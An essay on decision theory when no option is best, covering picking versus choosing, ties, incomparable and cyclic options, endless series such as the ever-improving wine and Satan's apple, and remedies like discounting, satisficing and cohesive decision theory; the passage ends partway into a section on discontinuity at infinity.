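# What decides an agent's behaviour when no available act is best

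## Picking, choosing and the ways a best act can be missing

Decision theory is the study of how an agent (a person, an animal, a firm, a computer program) acts or should act, given what it wants and believes. The standard rule is to take the best available option. Sometimes no option is best, or several are tied for best, and then the agent's preferences do not explain which act it performs. This happens in old philosophical puzzles, mathematical models of ideal agents, chess programs, and the AI agents that now shop and write code for people. Anyone who hopes to predict an agent from its goals needs to know what else determines its behaviour in these cases.

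The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser set out the subject's basic terms in a 1977 paper, *Picking and Choosing*. In their example, a shopper wants a can of soup and faces a shelf of identical cans. The shopper has no reason to prefer any one of them but takes one anyway, which they call picking. Choosing is the ordinary case, in which the act is "determined by the differences in one's preferences" over the alternatives. The legal scholar Sunstein quotes this definition of theirs in *Picking vs. Choosing*.

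The 1977 paper defines a picking situation by three conditions: the agent cannot take both options, is indifferent between them, and would rather take either one than go without. Indifference here means ranking the options as exactly equal, which is more than having no opinion. A shopper looking at two cans of soup is therefore not in a picking situation if she has the money and room for both, or if she would be just as happy with no soup.

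Pettigrew argues in *Normal Rationality*, a review of Ullmann-Margalit's collected essays, that people can pick even if no two things are exactly alike. The shopper need only not care about the differences (one can stands slightly to the left) or not know about them (one can went through the factory a minute later). Either way the shopper's own reasons are symmetrical, which is common in everyday life. Ben-Menahem (2020), in *Changing one’s mind*, finds two further cases in the 1977 paper. In one, a person faces two doors that look the same, with treasure behind one of them. The outcomes differ enormously, but the person has no evidence about which door is which. In the other, a traveller could compare hotels in detail and find reasons to prefer one, but the comparison would take more effort than it is worth, so the traveller books one without it. The hotels differ in value, but the traveller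 treats booking one as equal to booking another before doing the research.

People who face such situations often settle on a habit, such as always taking the left-hand can. Pettigrew describes this as a second-order decision, a decision about how to decide, and notes that it is awkward for economists who infer preferences from behaviour (the theory of revealed preference). The shopper adopted the habit because they had no preference, but someone who watched them take the left-hand can every week for a year would conclude that they preferred it. A small discount on the right-hand can, known as the sweetening test, would help to distinguish indifference from preference. An indifferent shopper would switch to the discounted can, while one who preferred the left-hand can by more than the discount would keep taking it.

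### Four structures

An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every other available option. It is maximal if no other available option is strictly better. Every optimal option is maximal, but a maximal option need not be optimal.

In a **tie**, more than one act is optimal. If a shopper values two cans at 5 each and a dented can at 3, the shopper's preferences rule out the dented can but don't determine which of the other two to take.

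**Incomparable options.** A job-seeker scores offers for pay and for interest but has no rate at which to trade one against the other. Job A gets 8 for pay and 3 for interest, job B gets 3 and 8, and job C gets 2 and 2. A and B both beat C. Both are maximal, because no offer beats them, but neither is optimal, because neither is at least as good as the other. The sweetening test shows that A and B are not tied. Raising A's pay score from 8 to 9 makes it better than the old A but still not better than B, whereas if A and B had been tied, the raise would have made A better than B.

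Philosophers disagree about how to explain such cases. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* lists several accounts, among them that the person lacks some relevant fact, that "better" is vague, and that some values simply do not compare. On the first account, a best or equal-best job exists but the job-seeker can't identify it. Philosophers also disagree about what to do. The economist Amartya Sen holds that it is rational to take any maximal option. *Optimization and Beyond* (2024) argues that this advice has no good justification and that the job-seeker faces a truly hard choice. The same paper describes a stricter test from the philosopher Isaac Levi, which admits an option only if it ranks top under at least one permissible weighting of the considerations. The two tests give different results for a compromise job D that scores 5 for pay and 5 for interest. D is maximal because neither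 A nor B beats it on both scores. It fails Levi's test because, on any weighted average of the two scores, D gets 5 while either A or B gets at least 5.5.

When pay and interest don't decide, the job-seeker could use a secondary criterion, such as taking the job nearest home. Herlitz (2019), in *Nondeterminacy, Two-Step Models, and Justified Choice*, shows that such two-step procedures can lead to inconsistent choices across menus. Suppose B is 1 km away, A is 5 km away, and an improved version of B, with 4 for pay and 8 for interest, is 10 km away. With all three on offer, the improved B eliminates B, and the job-seeker takes A because it is nearer than the improved B. If the improved B is withdrawn, neither A nor B beats the other, and the job-seeker takes B because it is nearer. They have switched from A to B because they lost an offer they were not going to take.

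**An endless series of better options.** Someone names a whole number *n* and receives a prize worth *n*/(*n* + 1), so naming 1 brings 1/2 and naming 2 brings 2/3. The supremum of these values, the smallest number that no prize exceeds, is 1, but no whole number brings a prize of 1. Whatever number the person names, the next one up is better, so no option is maximal, and therefore none is optimal. If the prize were *n* pounds, the values would not even have a finite supremum. Philosophers' usual example is a wine that improves every day it stays in the bottle, for ever.

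**A cycle.** A tenant compares three flats in pairs and prefers the one that scores higher on at least two of three criteria: rent, light and commute. Flat A scores 3, 2 and 1 on these, flat B scores 2, 1 and 3, and flat C scores 1, 3 and 2. A beats B on rent and light, B beats C on rent and commute, and C beats A on light and commute. Every flat loses to one of the others, so none is best, even though there are only three flats and every comparison has a clear answer.

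Why can't any of this, apart from ties, happen on a finite menu with a well-behaved ranking? Suppose the ranking is complete (for any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other) and transitive (if *x* is at least as good as *y*, and *y* as *z*, then *x* is at least as good as *z*). Pick up the first option on the menu. Compare it with the next one and keep the better of the two; if they tie, keep the one in hand. With *n* options this takes *n* − 1 comparisons, and by transitivity the option left at the end is at least as good as everything discarded along the way. So it is optimal. With jobs A and B some comparison has no answer. With the flats, the survivor may lose to something that went out earlier. With the whole numbers the procedure never ends. (An infinite menu can have an optimal option, of course. If the person could also ask for the prize of exactly 1, that would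 be it.)

The result does not require transitivity. Sen proved that a complete ranking with no cycles of strict preference is enough for a best option to exist, and that a maximal option needs only the absence of cycles. If we start at any option on a finite menu and keep moving to one that beats the current one, the absence of cycles means we never return to an earlier option, so we must eventually reach one that nothing beats. That option is maximal, and if the ranking is also complete, it is at least as good as all the others.

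The procedure for finding an optimal option includes the instruction "if they tie, keep the one in hand". With two optimal cans, the shopper therefore takes whichever came first. If the instruction were "take the new one", the shopper would take the other can. Both versions find an optimal option, and the shopper's preferences are the same in both.

### What settles the act

The general argument goes like this.

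1. An agent's preferences rule some acts out. The shopper leaves the dented can, and the job-seeker turns down job C.
2. They do not always single one out. In a tie, or among incomparable options, several acts survive. In a cycle or an endless series, a policy of never taking an option that another one beats would rule out everything, so the agent has to depart from that policy somewhere, and nothing in its preferences fixes where.
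3. The agent still does something. Doing nothing counts.
4. So some further feature of the agent explains which act it performs.

Two agents with the same preferences, beliefs and menu may still act differently, one taking the left-hand can and the other the right-hand one. Their preferences can't explain the difference. Whatever does explain it is the agent's selection rule, which might be a habit, the order in which a program searches, a time limit or a coin toss. A selection rule for options of equal value is a tie-breaking rule.

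Step 3 removes most of the difficulty from the most famous puzzle in this area. Buridan's ass, named after the medieval philosopher Jean Buridan, is a donkey that stands between two equally good piles of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer one. (Al-Ghazali had earlier posed the problem with a hungry man and two dates.) But starving is also one of the donkey's options, and eating either pile is better. A donkey that starves is still following a selection rule, but a terrible one, which is to stand still until one pile looks better.

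An act of this kind is arbitrary only in the sense that the agent's preferences do not determine it. It may still be perfectly predictable, as the left-hand habit is, and have an ordinary cause.

That last point is contested. Champagne (2015), in *Don't Be an Ass*, traces the dispute back to Leibniz, who thought that deciding without a preference would violate the principle that everything has a sufficient reason. Leibniz supposed that tiny unnoticed perceptions always tip the balance. Al-Ghazali concluded instead that agents must have a capacity to tell apart two similar things. Champagne leans towards al-Ghazali, and objects when the social theorist Jon Elster explains picks by something like perceptual salience, because on Champagne's view adding a cause turns the picking into a choosing.

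Champagne's worry seems to confuse causes with reasons. If a shaft of sunlight on the left-hand pile catches the donkey's eye and it walks left, the light caused the walk, but the donkey needn't value sunlit hay more than unlit hay. Stone (2011) seems right to say, in *The Concept of Picking*, that when reasons fail to single out an option, the agent falls back on a causal process that has nothing to do with reasons. The worry does apply if the light makes the hay look tastier, because the donkey has then acquired a preference and is choosing.

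An arbitrary pick can still be important, as it is for the person in front of the two doors, where a fortune depends on it. How an agent breaks ties can even affect its own payoff. Suppose Ann can stop a game, which pays her 2 and Ben 1, or pass the move to Ben, who then presses one of two buttons. Ben is indifferent between them because each pays him 3, but one pays Ann 4 and the other pays her nothing. If Ann knows that Ben breaks ties in her favour, she passes and he gets 3, but if she knows that he breaks them against her, she stops the game and he gets 1. *Tie-breaking in self interest cumulative subtraction games* (2025) reports the same effect in games where players subtract permitted numbers from a heap. For some heaps, a supposedly indifferent player ends up strictly better or worse off under a friendly tie-breaking rule than under an antagonistic one, and neither rule is always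 better.

*An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking* (2026), which covers settings including chess tournaments, sports leagues and elections, proves that even a well-designed rule cannot, in general, remove the arbitrary element. Every tie-breaking method has a part that the data determine and a part that its designer is free to set, and no honest method that breaks every tie can do without the free part.

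Picking in the strict 1977 sense covers only ties, because it requires indifference. The job-seeker is not indifferent between A and B, as the raise showed. The person naming a number is even further from indifference, since they strictly prefer 100 to 99 and 101 to 100, and will end up with a number they rank below another they could have named. The 1977 account therefore has to be extended to cover these cases, and this works better for some than for others. For a cycle, *Optimization and Beyond* proposes that the tenant treat all the flats in it as if they were equally good, and then pick. Some writers recommend the same treatment for incomparable maximal options, although that paper rejects it. The treatment would not work for an endless series, because it would make naming 1 as sensible as naming a million, and the person plainly prefers the million. Something other than the preferences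 has to determine where the person stops, but the preferences still count against stopping early.

An agent may also have reason to favour one selection rule over another, even when it has no reason to favour any of the options. *Choosing how to choose* considers an agent that uses a set of probabilities instead of a single one, and that rejects an option only if some other option does better on every probability in the set. Several options often remain. Under the paper's assumptions, the agent should not use a randomising device each time to choose among them, because some strategy that coordinates these choices has a higher expected value on every probability in the set.

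### Shoppers and charities

Researchers have studied human picking in laboratories and department stores for decades, and the best-known result came about by accident. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, had been trying to influence shoppers' judgements by changing the smell of garments, which had no effect. In one of their two studies, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 passersby which pair was the best quality and why. The passersby chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked directly whether it could have played a part, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer.

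*Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, by Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, gives the percentages that Wilson and Nisbett published a year later as 12, 17, 31 and 40 from left to right, a ratio nearer to 3.3. Later work does not support a universal bias to the right. One replication had mixed results, and another found the effect only when people were in a hurry. Nicholas Christenfeld found that shoppers in Californian supermarkets took 52% of items from the middle row of three, where chance would give 33%. Nakajima and colleagues repeated the supermarket study in Japan and found a mild lean to the right, with 738 items taken from the right-hand row and 620 from the left where a product filled two rows.

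An earlier experiment by Nakajima with other colleagues goes further, because it changed the suspected cause. The experimenters wrapped a blood-pressure cuff around one of each participant's arms, supposedly to monitor them, and sent them to a mock shop where each shelf held four identical objects. The cuff nudged people into using the other hand without their noticing. Those using the right hand took 62% of their items from the right-most position and 8% from the left-most. Those using the left hand took 7% from the right-most and 63% from the left-most. At least in that shop, the selection rule was mostly a matter of which hand was free. (Language-model agents show order effects of their own.)

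Some of the passersby who compared stockings may have been choosing rather than picking, at least from their own point of view. The interviewers had asked for the best pair, and anyone who came to believe that the right-hand pair was better was not indifferent. The study does show that position influenced people's answers when the quality of the stockings could not have, and that their own explanations left position out. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that this doesn't discredit introspection, because the proper object of introspection is the process of deciding and not whatever caused that process. That may be right, but such explanations are still of little use to an observer who wants to predict the next selection, because they omit position, which would help predict it.

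Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, studied the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity that scalp electrodes detect before a voluntary movement. In the 1980s Benjamin Libet and colleagues reported that it begins before people say they have decided to move, and many writers took this as evidence against free will. But people in such experiments were deciding when to flex a wrist or which button to press, and, as *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Scientific Epiphenomenalism* points out, they were indifferent between their options. In most decisions that matter, people are not indifferent.

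Maoz and colleagues therefore had 18 people make both sorts of decision with the same screens and keys. Each trial showed the names of two charities, which the participants had rated beforehand. In the deliberate trials, they chose the charity they wanted to donate $1000 to. In the arbitrary trials, each charity got $500 whichever key they pressed, so they had no reason to prefer one key over the other, even if they cared a great deal about the charities.

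Their behaviour fitted the design. Deliberate decisions took 2.33 seconds on average and arbitrary ones 0.99. When the two charities had similar ratings, deliberate decisions slowed from 2.13 to 2.52 seconds, while arbitrary ones barely changed. Consistency with the earlier ratings averaged 0.91 in deliberate trials and 0.52 in arbitrary ones, where 0.5 is chance. A clear readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary decisions but not before the deliberate ones. The evidence that it was completely absent before deliberate decisions is weaker than the evidence for the difference. A first statistical analysis was inconclusive, and a second, with a different baseline, gave moderate support for its absence. The difference remained when the researchers compared only each person's faster deliberate trials with their slower arbitrary ones, so the longer thinking time probably doesn't explain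 it.

They propose that noise breaks the tie. In their model, each of the two responses has a running total that drifts upwards with random jitter, and the first total to cross a threshold produces the movement. For an easy deliberate decision, the drift rates are 0.23 for the higher-rated charity and 0.06 for the other, with a noise setting of 0.08, so the higher-rated charity nearly always wins. For an easy arbitrary decision, the drift rates are 0.24 and 0.21 and the noise setting is 0.22, so jitter largely determines the outcome. When jitter of this kind is averaged backwards from the moment of crossing, it looks like a readiness potential. The model shows only that noise could break the tie. Preference may also have had some influence in the arbitrary trials, since consistency rose to 0.54 when one charity had a much higher rating than the other.

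## The wine that always improves and the endlessly divided apple

In 1983 the philosopher John Pollock asked when to drink a bottle of EverBetter Wine. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes a version in which the wine gets better for ever, whereas ordinary wine improves for a while and then goes bad. The puzzle needs an immortal owner, because a mortal one could drink the wine near the end of her life.

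Suppose that opening the bottle on day *t* is worth 1 − 1/(*t* + 1). The values are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, the same as the prizes for naming a whole number, so each day is worse than the next. Unlike someone naming a number, the owner can postpone the decision every morning. If she always follows the rule "wait if tomorrow is better", she never drinks the wine and gets 0, which is worse than opening it on any day, even though the rule is correct for every pair of days.

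In 1988 Edward Gracely posed a problem with higher stakes, the devil's offer, which Futility Closet's *The Devil's Game* (2012) retells. Ms. C is in hell and may play a single game of chance for her release. Her chance of winning is 1/2 if she plays today, 2/3 if she plays tomorrow, and so on, and if she loses she stays for ever. After a year her chance has reached about 0.997268, and waiting another day adds only about 0.000007. But 0.000007 of an infinite good is still infinite, while the extra day adds only a finite amount of torment, so waiting always seems better.

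Ms. C has no best day mainly because the value of getting out is infinite. Suppose instead that getting out is worth a million units and each day of waiting loses her one. Waiting from day *t* to day *t* + 1 raises her chance by 1/((*t* + 1)(*t* + 2)), so her best day is day 999, when the chance is 0.999. After that, each further day of waiting loses more than it gains.

In Chris Bertram's version, quoted in Agoraphilia's *The Devil in the Details* (2003), the devil tosses one coin on the first day, two on the second, and so on, and a single head is enough for release. The chance of release climbs much faster, to 31/32 on day 5 and 1023/1024 on day 10. In the comments under Crooked Timber's *Gambling with the devil* (2003), one reader worked through the argument for never playing and found the result plainly dumb. The reader guessed that they would wait about five days, but didn't claim that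 this was rational.

Cliff Landesman moved the puzzle to a charitable trust in 1995, and *The philanthropist’s paradox* tells a similar story. A donor who sees no reason to value happiness today above happiness tomorrow sets up a trust and tells the executors to keep investing until the money can do the most good. That point never comes, so the money never does any good. Dorf on Law's *When Does Charity Do the Most Good?* (2016) puts figures on the gain from waiting. At $100 a dose, $100 million buys a million people a year without symptoms. If the fund earns 3% a year after inflation, it can treat 1,030,000 people next year, and 4 million in a little under fifty years.

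### Setting a date

How useful the values of the days are to the owner of the wine depends on whether they have an upper bound. If day *t* is worth 1 − 1/(*t* + 1), the supremum is 1, and every day from 99 onwards is within 0.01 of it. Those days are ε-optimal for ε = 0.01, meaning that an owner who opens the bottle on any of them gets at most 0.01 less than she could have had on any other day. If she sets ε at 0.001 instead, she waits until day 999.

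If day *t* is worth *t*, she has no such guide. Neither day 99 nor day 1,000,000 is close to the maximum value, because there is no maximum. She can still set a target of 100, but a target of 200 would have been just as easy to set and worth twice as much.

Discounting can restore a best day. Suppose each day of delay multiplies the value by 0.99, so that opening on day *t* is worth *t* × 0.99^*t*. Waiting from day *t* to day *t* + 1 multiplies this value by 0.99(*t* + 1)/*t*, which is more than 1 before day 99, exactly 1 on day 99, and less than 1 afterwards. The value therefore rises until day 99, is the same on day 100, and then falls, so days 99 and 100 tie for best at about 36.6 units each.

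With a discount factor of 0.999, the tie moves to days 999 and 1000. In general, for the same wine, a factor of *d* makes two days tie whenever 1/(1 − *d*) is a whole number. Otherwise a single day is best (day 66 for a factor of 0.985). An observer who knew how the wine improves and that its owner slightly disliked waiting could still be wrong about the date by years without knowing the discount factor to the third decimal place. The date also depends on how the value grows. With the wine whose value never reaches 1, a factor of 0.99 makes days 9 and 10 tie.

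The tie still needs a tie-breaking rule. An owner who opens the bottle as soon as no later day is better drinks it on day 99, and one who waits whenever waiting is no worse drinks it on day 100. On a computer, rounding might break the tie, because binary arithmetic cannot store 0.99 exactly. The owner loses nothing by her own standards whichever day she chooses.

The charity's fund grows by a constant percentage, not a constant amount, so a discount factor doesn't produce a peak partway along. At 3% growth and a yearly factor of 0.98, each year of waiting multiplies the discounted good by 1.03 × 0.98, or about 1.009, so it is still always better to wait. At 0.96, the multiplier is about 0.989, and the executors should spend everything now. At exactly 1/1.03, which lies between the two, all years tie. Executors who give when indifferent then treat a million people immediately, while those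 who wait when indifferent never treat anyone, even though they never choose a worse option over a better one.

Is discounting a solution, then? It gives a different answer because it changes what the owner wants. If she really does value the wine at *t* on whatever day she drinks it, telling her to multiply by 0.99 doesn't help her get what she values. The factor is easier to defend as a fact about the world. If the bottle has a 1% chance of breaking each day, then planning to open it on day *t* has an expected value of *t* × 0.99^*t*, and the tie between days 99 and 100 comes back without any impatience on her part. (Counting only a fixed number of future days would also create a best day, namely the last one counted.)

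Some have argued for discounting in public policy because, if we gave future generations the same weight as ourselves, we would always reinvest our income and never enjoy it. Rendall (2018), in *Discounting and the Paradox of the Indefinitely Postponed Splurge*, rejects this argument. He claims that generations that gave equal weight to the future could never get trapped in endless saving, and that the real difficulty is that they cannot foresee the end of the world. Likewise, an owner of the ever-improving wine who knew that the bottle would break on day 500 would drink it on day 499.

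### Satan's apple

The owner of the wine makes one decision that she can keep postponing. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) look at infinitely many separate decisions, and argue that whether an agent makes them together or one after another can determine whether she ends up rich or ruined. Their main example is Satan's apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many numbered pieces, and Eve may take whichever she likes. She can take any finite number without harm, but if she takes infinitely many, God expels her from the Garden of Eden for greed. She wants above all to stay, and after that to eat as much apple as possible.

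In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) divides the apple into pieces of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each piece is worth its size to Eve, and expulsion is worth −10. Taking nothing is worth 0, taking everything is worth 1 − 10 = −9, and taking the first seven pieces is worth about 0.992.

In the all-at-once version, Eve chooses all her pieces in a single act. Satan points out that she does better to take piece 1, whatever she does about the others. If she takes finitely many others, piece 1 gives her more apple without penalty. If she takes infinitely many, she is leaving anyway and may as well have the extra apple. The same goes for every other piece, so she should take them all.

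The flaw is in the step from "taking piece 1 is better, whatever else she takes" to "she should settle on a set that contains piece 1". Arntzenius and colleagues explain why the step looks safe by comparing it with getting dressed for a party. If a pair of green trousers goes better than any other pair with every combination of shoes, socks and shirt you own, you should wear the green trousers. You have finitely many outfits, so at least one is best, and any best outfit must include the green trousers, because otherwise you could improve it by changing into them. This proof works only if a best outfit exists. Eve has no best set of pieces, since any finite set improves when she adds another piece, and any infinite set gets her expelled. So the proof doesn't apply to her, and its conclusion is false in her case, because taking every piece is much worse than taking none.

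On dominance, they argue that in infinite cases a rational agent need not take every option that is better whatever else the agent does. This defeats Satan's argument but leaves open how many pieces Eve should take.

To show what guidance remains when no option is best, Arntzenius and colleagues imagine God offering you any finite lifespan you like. If the value of a life rises with its length towards a ceiling, they think there can be a vague guideline to pick a very large number. If the value rises in proportion to length, there isn't even a vague guideline unless someone stipulates a threshold. What would cause a person to ask for one lifespan rather than another is also unclear. They call this a motivational puzzle and think it is nothing new, because we already accept that Buridan's ass will eat one of its bales of hay.

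This seems right as an answer about causes. Something will make the person say a number, perhaps the largest one they can easily name, and it need not be a reason. But the comparison with the donkey may understate how much the choice matters. The donkey gets the same meal from either bale, whereas two people who love life equally might ask for a thousand years and a million years, and one would then live a thousand times as long because of a habit in naming numbers.

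### One piece at a time

In the other version of the story, Satan offers Eve the pieces one by one. In Meacham's timing, the second offer comes 30 seconds after the first, the third 15 seconds after that, and so on, so all the offers are over within a minute of the first. What Eve should do now depends on whether she can bind herself, that is, fix her future acts so that she cannot reconsider them.

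If she can, she might commit at the start to only the first million pieces. This puts her back in the all-at-once case. She avoids disaster, but she has no best plan, because committing to a million and one pieces would have been slightly better.

If she can't bind herself, what she should do depends on her beliefs about her own future conduct. If she thinks that taking piece 1 will lead her to take everything, while refusing it will lead her to refuse everything, she should refuse it. But if she is certain that what she does now has no influence on what she does later, Satan's reasoning is sound at every step. Taking this piece is better whatever happens afterwards, so she should take it, and she should take the next one for the same reason. Resolving to stop after a million doesn't help, because when the next piece arrives she will have a good reason to break the resolution. Arntzenius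 and colleagues accept that Eve is then rationally required to get herself expelled.

To make this easier to accept, they replace Eve as the decision-maker with an infinite row of advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece and caring only about Eve. Adviser 37 cannot affect what the others do. Once the others have decided, Eve is better off with piece 37, so the adviser says yes, as do all the rest. A supporter of evidential decision theory, which judges an act partly by what it is evidence for, might tell adviser 37 to refuse because similar advisers will probably do likewise. Arntzenius and colleagues are causal decision theorists, who count only what an act brings about, and they reject this advice.

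They therefore argue that rational people may suffer because they cannot bind themselves, and that this suffering does not show that they were irrational.

The binding has to be extremely reliable. They credit Jamie Dreier with the point that even a tiny independent chance of a lapse on each offer is enough to defeat it. If Eve resolves to refuse every piece but has a one in ten million chance of taking each by accident, she will lapse about once in every ten million offers. Since there are infinitely many offers, she will end up with infinitely many pieces with probability 1.

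The ever-faster timetable also matters. If the offers came once a day, Eve could accept every one forever, and on any given day she would have taken only finitely many. Rubio (2017), in *God Meets Satan's Apple*, notes this solution and explains why it fails in general, using an example called St Peter's offer. You may have one day in heaven for each tick you make in an endless notebook, but you must make the ticks in hell. At one tick a second, a day in hell earns about 237 years in heaven, so another day of ticking always seems worthwhile, but someone who never stops spends eternity in hell.

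### Fred's zeros and ones

Eve always has a reason to take the next piece, but Arntzenius and colleagues also describe Fred, who has no reason to choose either way. Fred must say "0" or "1" on each of an infinite series of occasions, and he wins a big prize if he says "1" infinitely often. He cannot bind himself, and he is certain that what he says now will not influence what he says later. On each occasion, he reasons that his answer makes no difference, because he will win if he says "1" infinitely often on the other occasions and lose if he doesn't. He is indifferent every time, and he says "0" every time and wins nothing.

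Each of Fred's answers is a pick in the sense of the 1977 paper, as harmless as taking the left-hand can of soup. But his tie-breaking rule determines whether he gets the prize. He loses if he always says the smaller number, and wins if he always says the larger or alternates between them. If he tosses a fair coin, he wins with probability 1. The same is true if he uses a device that gives "1" one time in a million, as long as that chance stays the same. If the chance of a "1" halves on each occasion, from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8, he says it on average only once in the whole series, and with probability 1 he loses.

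The problem comes from confusing acts with policies. A policy is a rule that gives an agent's act for every history it might face. Fred is indifferent between the two answers on every occasion, but he is not indifferent between always saying "0" and always saying "1", since one of these policies wins and the other loses. An observer who checked his preferences one occasion at a time would find only ties and might conclude that his answers made no difference to him.

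The sweetening test makes this worse. Fred now gets a penny for his first "0", half a penny for his second, a quarter of a penny for his third, and so on. Saying "0" is then better on each occasion whatever else he does, which is the structure of Satan's apple. But if he says "0" every time, he gives up a big prize for a total of twopence.

Arntzenius and colleagues argue that whether Fred was irrational depends on something the story leaves out, namely whether he could have formed an intention at the start to say "1" every time. He may be able to do this even if he can't make an irrevocable plan, and it would make him more likely to say "1" infinitely often. If he could have formed the intention and didn't, he was irrational at the start. If he couldn't, or if he formed it and was unlucky, none of his decisions was irrational. This argument relies on the principle that rationality applies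 to individual decisions and never only to the whole pattern. They note that people who reject the principle can call Fred's sequence of answers irrational even if every answer in it was fine, and they mention an analysis of this kind by Robert Stalnaker.

They defend the principle by arguing that a person only faces particular decisions at particular times, so a norm about the whole pattern could not move anyone to act. That seems a fair point about advice to Fred. It is less persuasive for someone designing Fred, or writing the program that plays his game, because that person makes a single decision about the whole pattern and has an obvious reason to write "1" as the default.

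### Good enough, merely better, or always wrong

Meacham needs standard decision theory to give some verdict even when every option is worse than another, and so adopts a form of satisficing, which means accepting anything that reaches a set threshold. If there are best acts, the agent must take one of them. If there are none, the agent may take any act within 1/10^*n* of the supremum or, where there is no supremum, any act worth at least 10^*n* units, for some large *n*. If *n* is only 2, to keep the figures small, then from day 99 the agent may open the wine whose value approaches 1, and from day 100 the wine worth *t* on day *t*. If *n* is 3, the days are 999 and 1000.

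So *n* now sets the date, as the discount factor did before, and the owner's preferences don't supply it. Utilities, the numbers that represent how much an agent values things, also have no natural unit. Multiplying all the values by 1000 doesn't change what the owner prefers, but the rule with *n* = 2 then makes her wait until day 99,999 for the first wine and lets her open the second on day 1. For the wine with a ceiling, she can avoid this problem by measuring her shortfall as a fraction of the distance between the worst outcome and the supremum, which is the same in any units, and aiming for, say, 99% of that distance. The wine without a ceiling has no such distance, so ε-optimality cannot be extended to it.

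*Consequences of the Non-Existence of Perfect Theoretical Rationality* argues against the idea of "good enough" itself. Someone who can have either 999 units or a million, and takes 999, is being quite irrational. But if the same person can have any number of units they name, and names 999, a satisficer with a low enough threshold has to call this rational. It is hard to see how adding options that the person doesn't take could make a foolish choice sensible.

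Sen's α, a principle that Rubio includes among the norms for such problems, makes this objection exact. Under α, an option that is choice-worthy on some menu stays choice-worthy when other options are removed. Suppose that 999 is choice-worthy on the menu of all whole numbers. If we then remove everything except 999 and a million, α implies that 999 is still choice-worthy, but it obviously isn't. The same argument applies to every other number, because there is always a larger one. We therefore have to reject at least one of three claims: the rule that one should take the better of two options, the claim that something on the endless menu is choice-worthy, and α itself.

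The philosopher Michael Slote is willing to give up the last, holding that there are rational dilemmas, situations in which a person acts irrationally whatever they do. *The Number Choosing Game* similarly argues that no stopping point has an objective justification, and that perfect rationality therefore does not exist even in theory.

This view is consistent, but it makes "irrational" a much less useful word. Someone who asks God for one more minute of life and someone who asks for a billion years would both be irrational, and we would need another word for what is wrong with the first request. It also means criticizing people for something they could not have avoided. Meacham accepts that a bad result doesn't count against a decision rule if no other rule could have prevented it, and it is hard to see why people should be judged more harshly.

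It seems better to give up α for endless menus. When the only alternative is a million, "you could have had a million" is a fair complaint against taking 999, because taking the million would have avoided it. On the endless menu, any choice of number is open to that kind of complaint, so it can't be what rules out 999 in particular. A satisficer can still keep two other norms from Rubio's paper: the worst option is never permissible, and an option is impermissible if it is worse than an impermissible one. A threshold is consistent with both norms, but they don't determine where it lies. In the wine case, they rule out never opening the bottle and allow opening it on any day, including the first.

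Where value has no upper limit, Arntzenius and colleagues suggest only ranking the options. Asking for two years of life is better than asking for one, and three is better still, but there is no further fact about which request is rational. This seems right for the wine worth *t*, because any threshold would be arbitrary. But the ranking is a poor instruction, because an owner who reads it as "move to whatever ranks higher" will wait every day and never drink. Randomising doesn't help, since she would have to choose one lottery over dates from an endless series of better ones. If she is to drink, something other than the ranking must cause her to stop waiting.

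### Does binding excuse the disaster?

Neither a threshold nor a ranking helps Eve if she decides piece by piece and cannot bind herself. She can set her threshold at seven pieces, but when the eighth arrives, taking it is still better than refusing. Arntzenius and colleagues think this is bad luck for Eve rather than an objection to the theory she follows.

Meacham turns their view into a general claim, the Binding Principle: if a decision theory gives a counterintuitive result only for agents who cannot bind themselves, that result does not count against the theory. Meacham thinks the principle is false, and compares it with an excuse made for causal decision theory in another case. A man must go to Damascus or Aleppo, and Death, who is very good at predicting him, is already waiting in the city he expects the man to choose. As soon as the man leans towards one city he has reason to prefer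 the other, so his decision is unstable. Defenders have replied that the instability disappears if he can let a coin decide. If Death cannot predict the coin, the man has a 50% chance of surviving. But a man with such a coin is in a much better situation, so the theory's result for him does not excuse its result for a man without one. Meacham adds that omniscience would help too, but nobody ignores a theory's failures because they would not arise for the omniscient.

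The reply would be weak if every theory ruined Eve. But Meacham constructs one that doesn't, called cohesive decision theory. Instead of asking on each occasion which act is best, the agent evaluates complete strategies, using the beliefs and values she had at the outset:

value of strategy *S* = the sum, over all possible outcomes *w*, of (initial probability of *w* if she follows *S*) × (initial value of *w*).

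She then does whatever a top-scoring strategy prescribes for her situation. This is a different rule for deciding, so it requires no vow or willpower. For Eve, "take seven pieces and stop" scores 0.992 and "take everything" scores −9, so the theory permits her to stop. She also needs Meacham's threshold here, because no strategy scores highest. Standard causal decision theory fails even by its own criterion, because a rule of taking only the first 100 pieces would have far better effects in Satan's apple.

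Under the cohesive rule, every strategy on which Fred says "1" infinitely often scores the same, and every other strategy scores lower. He still faces a tie, now between strategies, but he wins the prize however he breaks it.

Meacham lists some of the theory's drawbacks. Under it, an alcoholic who would enjoy an evening at the bar without drinking should go, because going and not drinking is the best strategy, even if the alcoholic is nearly certain to start drinking on arrival. Standard theory takes the predictable lapse into account, so under it the alcoholic should stay at home. The cohesive rule therefore does well if the agent will keep following it, but can do badly otherwise. Meacham doesn't claim that the rule is the correct theory, and the argument requires only that such a rule exists. If some rule keeps Eve in the Garden without binding, her lack of binding cannot be the whole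 explanation of her expulsion. That seems enough to defeat the Binding Principle, although standard theory may still be the best one overall.

### A money pump with infinitely many strokes

In *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014) identify a feature these puzzles share, which they call discontinuity at infinity. The values of Eve's plans to take one piece, two pieces, three pieces and so on rise steadily towards 1, but the plans themselves approach the plan of taking every piece, whose value is −9. Likewise, the value of opening the wine on day *t* rises towards 1 as *t* grows, but the value of never opening it is 0.

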